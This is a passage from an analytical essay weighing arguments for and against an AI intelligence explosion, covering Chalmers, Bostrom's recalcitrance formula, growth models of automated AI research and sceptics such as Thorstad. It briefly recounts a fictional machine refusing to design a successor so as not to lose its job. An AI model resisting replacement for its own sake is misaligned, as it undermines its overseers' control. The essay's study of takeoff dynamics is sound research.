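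The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection to Chalmers's argument. Chalmers answered that his definitions already rule out shrinking steps, since each machine in the series must beat its creator by at least δ. This is correct, but someone still has to show that a next step of that size is always possible, which is what the proportionality thesis was supposed to establish. Chalmers agreed that the success of his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to the symposium on his paper had focused on it.

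He defends the thesis with an analogy. Alan Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, he argues, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might therefore lead to a gain of much more than 10 per cent in the next machine. The example shows that a little extra talent can matter a great deal, but Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered. His success is weak evidence of what the same extra talent would achieve after many generations of machines had already found the best ideas.

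The argument also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers points out that if it works on one scale, it almost always fails on some other. Suppose intelligence grows by 10 per cent every generation. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one extra unit, the same machines gain a constant amount each generation, which is a shrinking percentage of their previous score. Nobody has found a natural unit of intelligence that would settle which scale is right.

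He therefore offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires that some ability, such as programming, helps to produce more of itself, and that the abilities people care about rise along with it. This version is easier to test, but it is also weaker, because machines could become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at running a hospital or ending a war.

Chalmers repeats another test of the argument, suggested by a teacher in the audience at one of his talks. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion", but nobody expects one. We may not know how to train the first superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better.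 The limits of the pupils' brains would also bring diminishing returns. The wording of the argument is the same in both cases, so someone who accepts Good's version has to explain what makes AI design different from teaching.

Software has so far behaved more like the bottom row of the table. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the next 3 per cent, and after a few more the gains fall to zero. He distinguishes this from true recursive self-improvement, which was purely theoretical in 2015 and in which a system replaces its whole approach several times and gets better at improving itself.

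Eleven years later, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed systems based on language models and found a similar pattern. When a model criticises and revises its own answers, the answers stop improving after a few rounds. Systems that rewrite parts of their own code still depend on tests that people designed. The review concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. This is only weak evidence against Good's argument, because most of these systems leave the underlying model unchanged, and revising an answer is a much smaller task than designing a better model. But the results show that feeding a system's output back into it isn't enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

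### The defeaters

The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, or motivational, as when people or machines don't want to take the next step or actively prevent it. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. Good had already come across an example in a science-fiction story, where a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

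Allowing for wars and bans is reasonable, since no argument about intelligence could rule them out. A shortage of resources is harder to classify. If an AI can design a better chip but has to wait three years for a factory, it is unclear whether it lacks the capacity to build its successor or only the right circumstances. Chalmers admits that this distinction is blurry. He thinks there is probably enough energy for many generations of AI+, but he doesn't estimate the computing power, data or experiments that each generation would need. Someone who thinks these will run short can therefore accept all his premises and still expect no explosion.

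### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky addressed the size of the gains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for what a mind gains when it uses its thinking to produce more or better thinking. An AI might use its work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more work towards further improvements. Whether there is an explosion depends on how these returns change as the AI improves.

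Nobody has watched an AI go through this process, so Yudkowsky looks for evidence in the past, including human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains unless the extra thinking kept improving survival and reproduction. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, brain growth should have slowed to almost nothing. Yudkowsky sees no sign of such a slowdown in the fossil record.

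He also compares humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three to four times as large and has much the same basic structure, but only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. On this evidence, a modest change in the brain produced an enormous change in ability. Evolution achieved this without any reinvestment, since our ancestors used their larger brains to hunt and compete with one another, not to redesign their brains. An AI that could redesign itself would add a feedback loop to a process that had already produced large gains without one.

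The argument has several weaknesses. Natural selection favours reproduction, so if people mainly needed larger brains to outwit other people with larger brains, it could have kept favouring them even though each increase did little for anyone's ability to solve technical problems. Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees also comes from culture. People with brains as large as ours lived without farming for well over a hundred thousand years, and the later change was in the knowledge they inherited. Language may have made this accumulation possible in a single step that can't be repeated. Yudkowsky discusses the possibility of such one-time gains and the bias that arises because only a lineage that succeeded could study its own past.

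I think the evidence from evolution counts against one sceptical view, that intelligence hit steeply diminishing returns before reaching the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens beyond that level, because it covers only the improvements from apes to humans, made by mutation and selection. Good's argument requires strong returns above the human level, with engineers or machines making the improvements. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have measured those returns. He called for researchers to write down explicit curves and check which ones history rules out.

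### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom gave a simple way to write such curves in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort each further unit of intelligence requires. At first, people supply most of the effort. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of it.

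To see what the formula implies, suppose that the system does all the work after the crossover and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. With suitable units, the formula becomes

dI/dt = I / R

where R is recalcitrance. If R is constant and equal to 1, dI/dt = I, which is ordinary exponential growth. If R rises in step with intelligence, so that R = I, the two cancel and dI/dt = 1. The system works harder every year, but the work gets harder at the same rate, so intelligence rises by the same amount each year. The first doubling takes one year, the next takes two, and the one after that takes four.

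| Recalcitrance | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with intelligence (R = I) | 1 | 9 | 999 |
| Constant (R = 1) | 0.69 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The rows correspond to exponents of 0, 1 and 2 in the growth equation dA/dt = A^p. Even constant recalcitrance gives only exponential growth. Intelligence approaches infinity at a definite date, as it does after one year in the bottom row, only if further improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter.

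Bostrom assumed falling recalcitrance in the example where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, as in Moore's law, and the system adds an equal effort of its own at the start, which then grows with its intelligence. If constant effort doubles intelligence at regular intervals, the same effort produces a larger absolute improvement each time, so recalcitrance must be falling.

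Chalmers describes a simpler version, the "speed explosion", which goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by researchers who are themselves AIs running on those computers. Because faster computers make the researchers think faster, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This assumes that each doubling requires only thought, and the same amount every time. Chip companies have needed growing numbers of researchers to keep Moore's law going, which is one reason Thorstad rejects Bostrom's and Chalmers's growth assumptions.

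Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. A machine that learned to read with real understanding could quickly absorb the world's libraries, and if the software arrived late, there might already be enough computers to run it very fast or in many copies. But a system can use up both reserves. Language models have already used some of the first by reading a large share of the public internet, and they haven't reached superintelligence. We can't infer from a low value of R at one moment that it will stay low while intelligence grows a thousandfold.

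The formula can't settle this, because recalcitrance is whatever effort each improvement turns out to need. The formula is therefore true of any history, including one in which progress stops. It is useful because forecasters who apply it have to state how they expect recalcitrance to change.

### The room above human ability

This argument matters little if humans are already close to the limit of what any mind can do. I. J. Good assumed that they aren't when he defined an ultraintelligent machine. That assumption needs its own defence, because work on improving machines could yield high returns right up to a limit just above human intelligence.

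One argument is that it would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were the highest possible. Humans built a civilisation almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as any species was able to, which suggests we are near the minimum intelligence needed to do so. McDermott rejected Chalmers's case for superintelligence but agreed that it would be surprising if this minimum were also the maximum possible. Chalmers goes further and says it would be surprising if the two were even close, because evolution has explored so little of the space of possible minds.

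In 1965 Good expected the parts of a computer to switch about a million times faster than those of a brain, and modern chips have exceeded that speed. A machine that thought like a good engineer but a thousand times faster would do about three years of thinking a day. Good also recognized that comparing switching speeds overstates the computer's advantage, because a brain does an immense number of things at once.

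The argument from size is less conclusive. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can fill several buildings. But Good cited an estimate that whales have three times as many neurons as people, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If they aren't, how a brain uses its neurons matters at least as much as how many it has.

Software also has advantages that no brain shares. Yampolskiy lists instant copying, working without rest, easy editing and the direct sharing of memories and skills between systems, so once one copy has learned a job, all of them can do it. Copying means that software could far outperform a single human even if no copy is especially clever. Chalmers uses this as a fallback in case human algorithms are already close to the best possible. He argues that a being that did in one second what the Manhattan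 Project's hundreds of scientists did in five years would still be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. Vinge's objection that a very fast dog would still have no human insights has less force here, because these minds could already do physics.

The narrow range of human talent also supports the claim that going from human-level to superhuman machines would be cheap. The argument is that Newton's brain was built to almost the same plan as everyone else's, so whatever set him apart must have been a small difference. Good (1962) guessed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that getting from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton, and beyond, would add only a small percentage. In 1965 he thought it fairly probable that twice the cost of a human-level machine would buy an ultraintelligent one.

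Chess supports half of this. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played in human tournaments at the level of a modest amateur. It took another thirty years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, so the range of human talent was wide for chess programs. But they kept improving after they passed the best humans, and today no human can compete with the best of them.

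The room for improvement also depends on the task. There is none in noughts and crosses, because any careful adult already plays perfectly. A superintelligence may do little better than we do at forecasting the weather more than a few weeks ahead, since tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Designing AI looks much more like chess than noughts and crosses. Still, we can know that much better designs exist without knowing how hard they are to find.

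### What the argument can't do without

Good's argument requires that machines can design better machines, that there is enough room for improvement to add up to something dramatic, and that returns don't fall too fast. The second claim is well supported, at least for technical work. The third is the weak point. Good assumed it, Chalmers defended it with an analogy, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom explained clearly what one would have to measure but did not measure it.

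The case offers almost no support for the claims about scarce inputs and economic change. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and suggested, half seriously, valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although he admitted that the value might be negative. This valuation doesn't show that factories, hospitals and governments would change quickly once the machine existed. The speed of the change is also open, since Chalmers's version allows decades for each step and the faster versions assume the favourable returns that are in dispute.

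Good also started from a machine that surpasses people at everything, which is more than the loop needs. Chalmers noted that, in principle, the loop could begin with a system well below human level overall, as long as it could design a significantly better one. Forecasters who take this route can ask how much AI research a given system does and how much that speeds up progress, without waiting for an ultraintelligent machine or defining general intelligence.

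## The case from an expanding workforce of AI researchers

Forecasters who start from ordinary AI systems usually picture these systems joining the research staff of an AI company, first as assistants and later as substitutes for human researchers, rather than a single program rewriting its own code. This staff builds better AI systems, which then join it in larger numbers. Each system only has to do the job of a good AI researcher, because the company can run many copies of it.

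*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument in its current form. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate AI research. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" loosely to mean years of progress within months. It concentrates on software, which covers algorithms, data, code and the way a company runs its research, because improvements there feed back fastest.

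### Copies and parallel work

In the mechanism Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

An AI workforce can expand quickly because a trained model can be copied. Educating one human researcher takes more than twenty years. Training a leading AI model takes a huge amount of computing power, but running it takes far less, so the machines that trained it can run many copies at once. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that they could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model of the time, each writing about ten words a second.

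Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from the amount of text that models can produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens per run gives 20 million AI researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the number between 2 million and 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

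This would use all of OpenAI's capacity for running models and leave none for customers. The estimate also assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computation to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The workforce would still grow as later improvements reduced the computation each copy needed, but it would start much smaller.

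Thousands of copies can test thousands of ideas at once, but some will duplicate each other's work, and some problems can't be solved until others are. Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers would still matter a great deal, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. I find this only partly convincing. A company that lost nine-tenths of its staff would give up projects it considers valuable, while one that added nine times its current staff might have to assign them to projects it had rightly ignored.

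The second part of the mechanism could turn a single jump in speed into continuing acceleration. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. They say the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They also identify four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time however many researchers there are, such as training a large model. They conclude only that an explosion is consistent with the evidence.

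### Jones's equation for research

To compare the growth of the workforce with diminishing returns, economists use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the total research effort. Then, in suitable units,

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

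When research effort is constant, this is the growth equation from the first section with p = 1 − β. A fixed group of researchers therefore improves A at a falling percentage rate whenever β is above zero.

Steady progress therefore requires more and more research. If effort grows by a constant percentage each year, A eventually grows by λ/β times that percentage. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is 2 and effort doubles every year, efficiency doubles twice a year.

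None of this produces an explosion by itself. In Jones's original model people do the research, and better technology doesn't create more researchers.

### Adding AI to the equation

Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which AI capability contributes to research effort. They hold the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power fixed. They also assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute combine into a single quantity, R. This assumption lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI research would achieve, but it may be wrong.

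As before, efficiency affects further improvement by two paths. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in *A* raises AI capability by *a* per cent, and that each extra per cent of capability raises research effort by *b* per cent. The path through AI then adds about *λab* per cent to the speed of improvement.

The direct path adds 1 − β per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects together come to more than 1 per cent:

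1 − β + λab > 1

Subtracting 1 from both sides and adding β gives λab > β. Dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × b × a > 1

The product of three factors must be greater than one: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

The table below uses invented values, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. I chose the units so that the first doubling of A takes one year in every column.

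| Invented example | Stronger link | Weaker link | No help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research (λ/β) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Response of research effort to capability (b) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Response of capability to efficiency (a) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 13.6 months | 23 years |
| Time for A to grow about a thousandfold | 7.5 years | 10.7 years | 75 years |

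The doublings get shorter in the first column and slowly get longer in the second, but over the first ten, these two cases resemble each other far more than either resembles the third. Whether a loop exceeds the threshold determines what happens in the long run. A loop just below it can still transform the pace of research for a decade, and one just above it may take years to produce anything that looks like an explosion.

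The condition also avoids a difficulty in Chalmers's argument, which works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others. Suppose a forecaster squares the capability score. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then raises the score by about twice as many per cent as before, but each 1 per cent rise in the score adds half as much research, so the product of the two effects stays the same. The forecaster can therefore use any reasonable measure of capability, as long as both links use the same one.

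How research effort responds to capability is the hardest of the three to estimate. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. Nobody yet understands well how higher test scores translate into better research.

### When AI does all the research

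Eth and Davidson simplify the problem by starting from the moment when AI can do every task in AI research. They hold the hardware constant and ask whether progress then speeds up or fizzles out.

Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. Each researcher needs less hardware but doesn't become smarter or faster. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling requires. In one version of the model the number triples each time, and in the other it rises by half.

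| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if it rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In both versions, ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last. If the number of papers needed triples each time, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. If it rises by half, the workforce grows faster and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. If it exactly doubled, every doubling of efficiency would take two months.

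The framework uses a single number, r, to compare the effect of a growing workforce with that of rising research difficulty. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. It is about 0.6 in the version that fizzles and 1.7 in the one that explodes. Much of the later debate concerns r because forecasters can estimate it before AI automates anything, by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Even with an r of only 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year if the first doubling took a month. Davidson and Houlden (2025) later extended the framework in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* to cover the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software.

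The condition r > 1 is a special case of the three-part product. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, and doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, the other two factors multiply to 1 and only r is left. Chan and colleagues examine when efficiency gains enlarge the workforce in proportion. They do if they reduce the compute needed to run models, because halving the compute per copy doubles the number of copies. If the gains reduce the compute needed to train models, the company gets better researchers instead of more of them. One then has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable".

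Before full automation, r has to be well above 1. A result in Cunningham and colleagues shows roughly how far. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, 1 per cent more of an input raises research effort by that input's share of the budget. Suppose that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency provides 1 per cent more AI labour:

- If AI labour is a tenth of the research budget, effort rises by 0.1 per cent, and r must be above 10.
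- If it is half the budget, r must be above 2.
- If it is the whole budget, r must be above 1.

An estimate of r slightly above 1 therefore doesn't show that AI progress is already self-sustaining, and a rough calculation for 2026 puts the loop below the threshold. Automation matters so much to this case because, as the example shows, the loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work, even if r never changes. But if experiments continue to take up half of the budget, AI labour will account for only the other half even after all the human work is automated. Eth and Davidson leave experiments out of their basic model and treat them as a possible obstacle.

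### A genius and a crowd of students

All these equations treat research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

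Tadepalli therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed hardware and a fixed human staff.

Efficiency alone isn't enough. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks in a research project and every task is essential. Unlimited copies of the AI would finish its share at once, but human researchers would still have to do the remaining tenth. Even if they all moved to it, the project would go at most ten times as fast. The limit is higher in Tadepalli's model, because extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, but more copies can't raise that limit unless the AI can also do more of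 the tasks.

Greater capability isn't enough either, because if AI learns to do more tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work.

This model makes an explosion easier to reach in one respect. Although AI never automates all of research in the model, progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough.

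Chan and colleagues also doubt that any number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius, but they take this as a reason to think existing estimates of r may be too low. If talent is so hard to replace, a more capable model adds more to research than their own assumption of proportional growth implies. Both points can be right, because counting researchers overstates the value of extra copies and understates the value of extra ability. The overall error depends on whether AI progress mostly provides more copies or more ability.

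### What remains of Good's argument

The workforce version requires only AI systems that match experts in one occupation, rather than the ultraintelligent machine that was Good's most demanding assumption. Good also didn't explain why a machine that outdoes any one engineer would outdo the whole profession, and the workforce version fills this gap with millions of copies. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the workforce version makes it depend on a condition that could be false.

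The case still depends on the claim that AI can do AI research, which includes choosing which ideas are worth testing as well as writing the code to test them. It also requires that software still has a lot of room to improve. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do, but they see no reason to think that this limit lies just above the first systems able to automate AI research. If it does, the product could start above 1 and fall below it before software had improved much.

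The explosion in the toy model ends with an enormous number of AI researchers, none of them cleverer than the first. To reach superintelligence, a company would also have to turn its efficiency gains into more capable models, for example by using better training methods to train a larger one. Eth and Davidson note that companies already prefer to do this. Developers were much more excited by the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than by a cheaper version of GPT-3.5.

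AI companies hold most of the evidence that forecasters need to test this case. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of companies' research budgets spent on running AI researchers, although this share largely determines how strong the loop is.

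## The case against expecting a singularity

Serious sceptics deny that AI's help with AI research will lead to a lasting acceleration in progress, or that better AI will quickly transform the world. Few dispute that AI will keep getting better, and many accept that it already helps with the research.

Thorstad disputes the predicted acceleration. He denies that gains in intelligence will outpace diminishing returns and scarce inputs for long enough to make machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. For the sake of argument, he accepts that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

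### Five reasons for doubt

He first argues that the burden of proof is on those who expect a singularity. Very few things grow at an accelerating rate over several orders of magnitude, so the hypothesis is unlikely before considering the specific evidence for it. Its proponents therefore need to show more than that an explosion is possible or that nothing rules it out.

How much evidence someone needs depends heavily on how probable they thought the hypothesis was beforehand. If evidence is ten times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, a person who started at 1 per cent should move to about 9 per cent, while a person who started at 20 per cent should move to about 71 per cent. Anyone who reads economic history as Roodman does, as one long acceleration, will start well above 1 per cent. But Roodman measured world output, whereas the hypothesis is about intelligence.

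The next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the last may take weeks. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder for any researcher to find. They would avoid only one cause of it, the growing time people need to learn what earlier researchers found.

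Bottlenecks and physical limits are two further reasons to doubt that a singularity will happen. Even a very fast research process has to wait for mines, power stations and chip factories, and one slow step can hold up the whole loop. Chip designers already struggle with circuits that overheat and with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. A shortage of electricity is both a bottleneck and a physical limit, so the two reasons shouldn't count as independent.

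Eth and Davidson's toy model shows that diminishing returns don't by themselves rule out acceleration. A reader raised a similar objection under Riley Harris's summary of the paper, and another replied that the paper never presents diminishing returns as decisive, only as an obstacle that a strong enough argument must overcome. That reading is fair, and it means that measurements of the returns matter more than the general principle.

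### Faster hardware and smarter machines

The last reason is that intelligence has grown more slowly than hardware. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially, while performance improved only roughly linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972, and it is hard to see what that would mean. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, hardware must grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

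This is a good argument against anyone who infers machine intelligence from a chart of computing power. But the evidence from games depends on the choice of scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead should score about a hundred. Equal gains in rating therefore multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. But nobody would say that a program that wins by a hundred to one is ten times as intelligent as one that wins by ten to one. The chess record can't show how fast intelligence grew, because neither Elo ratings nor the odds of winning measure intelligence.

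### The missing growth assumption

Chalmers claims that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. Thorstad points out that this claim rests on a single comparison, between Turing and an average person in the early days of computing. The comparison also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design a computer.

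Bostrom gave five reasons to expect that each further unit of intelligence will take little effort to achieve, which he calls low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but limited: engineers could simplify the first simulated brain, train systems on more text, or add hardware. A machine that absorbed the Library of Congress would learn only what humanity already knows, and that knowledge hasn't made humanity superintelligent. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might be enough, and that systems might suddenly improve once they rely mostly on general reasoning. Thorstad regards both as restatements of the hope for an intelligence explosion rather than evidence for one.

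To get his curve to infinity, Bostrom also treats Moore's law as steady doubling under roughly constant effort. But chip companies kept adding researchers, which suggests that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, rose.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses Bostrom's own framework to argue that an AI system couldn't set off an intelligence explosion by rewriting its algorithms. Further gains in intelligence would depend on hardware and data, which would probably get harder to obtain as the system improved. The paper concedes that this argument isn't decisive, and later progress weakens it, since better algorithms have greatly reduced the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. But people with growing budgets found those improvements, so we don't know whether a system working alone could have found them.

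Thorstad makes a convincing case that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplied the growth assumption they needed. His paper came out in 2024, before Eth and Davidson or Chan and colleagues published their versions of the workforce argument, so it doesn't address their estimates.

### Defending a smaller explosion

One reply, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI models can do, in ways that matter for safety.

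Thorstad's own argument allows for this, since he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objection rests on small losses that compound over many rounds. Suppose the first round of self-improvement doubles a system's ability, a gain of 100 per cent, and each later gain is a fifth smaller than the one before. After three rounds the system is 5.9 times as able as at the start, compared with 8 times if the gains had held steady. But it can never reach 57 times its starting level, while steady doubling would make it more than 1,000 times as able after ten rounds. The sceptic is right about the long run in this example, but a nearly sixfold increase within a few months could still give a model dangerous new abilities between one safety test and the next.

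In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought's Tom Davidson defend both the strong singularity hypothesis and a "weak" one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. They also offer evidence and a mathematical model in favour of strong growth. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad dismissed the weak hypothesis as an entirely different claim and accused people of using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said. He is right about the history, since Chalmers and Bostrom predicted far more than a short burst. But the weaker claim could still be true, and his five reasons count much less against it.

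A reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson challenged their assumption that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, arguing that a company staffed by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that hiring people also has diminishing returns, because each new recruit tends to be less able than the last, while a copy is as good as the original and can learn new things. The reader accepted that a few copies would increase output almost proportionally but doubted that many would. The workforce case involves millions of copies, so it depends on how output grows at a scale with which no one has experience.

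There is also a mathematical reason to reject the most extreme forecast, that growth will reach infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can't happen unless the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose that building a successor always takes three months and that each system's ability is the square of the last one's. Starting from 2, ability reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after a year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite on every date. The result therefore doesn't rule out changes that would overwhelm any institution.

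### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet denied that intelligence is a single quantity that machines could increase. In a 2017 essay, whose summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and much of human intelligence lies outside brains, in civilisation. Chollet thought that our environment currently limits what we achieve more than our brains do, so a better brain alone would change little. He accepted that AI would help civilisation advance, but according to Mind Matters (2018) he expected the advance to be linear, like that of science.

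*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. Over recorded history, techne has grown enormously while the human brain has changed little.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that humans have almost supernatural powers from a chimpanzee's perspective, and that the civilisation of 2017 would look magical to people from 1517. The second comparison supports Chollet at least as much as his critics, because those five centuries changed civilisation, not brains. The reply also mentions programs that had recently become much better at Go without redesigning themselves. A Go program can practise against itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game.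 Nobody can practise running a country that way, so fast progress at Go is weak evidence of fast progress everywhere.

Later AI progress has both weakened and supported Chollet's argument. A single language model can now write software, translate between dozens of languages and answer medical exam questions, which makes it hard to maintain that general ability does not exist. But models learned much of that ability from human writing, as one would expect if much of human intelligence lies in civilisation. To go beyond that writing, they need a way to test new ideas, which in AI research usually means running experiments. The machines' environment may also improve as they do. Millions of AI systems doing research and sharing results would have something like a culture of their own, and Chollet's comparison with a lone brain would no longer apply.

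*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence, which some forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on. An AI system can be outstanding at some tasks and still fail at others that look obvious, so forecasters can't assume that a machine that is superhuman at programming will also be superhuman at medicine or politics. This objection doesn't defeat those forecasts, though. In his interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad conceded that one could replace "intelligence" with a hundred different tests. If machines were on course to far exceed people on all of them, the prospect would be hardly less worrying because the tests don't measure intelligence.

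Another objection is that nothing special happens at the human level of intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) attributes this objection to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who argued that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. One answer, from the workforce case, is that human level is where AI can replace the people who now do the research. Walsh also argued that some problems are too hard for any computer. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies that a superintelligence wouldn't have to solve those, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

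### AI as a normal technology

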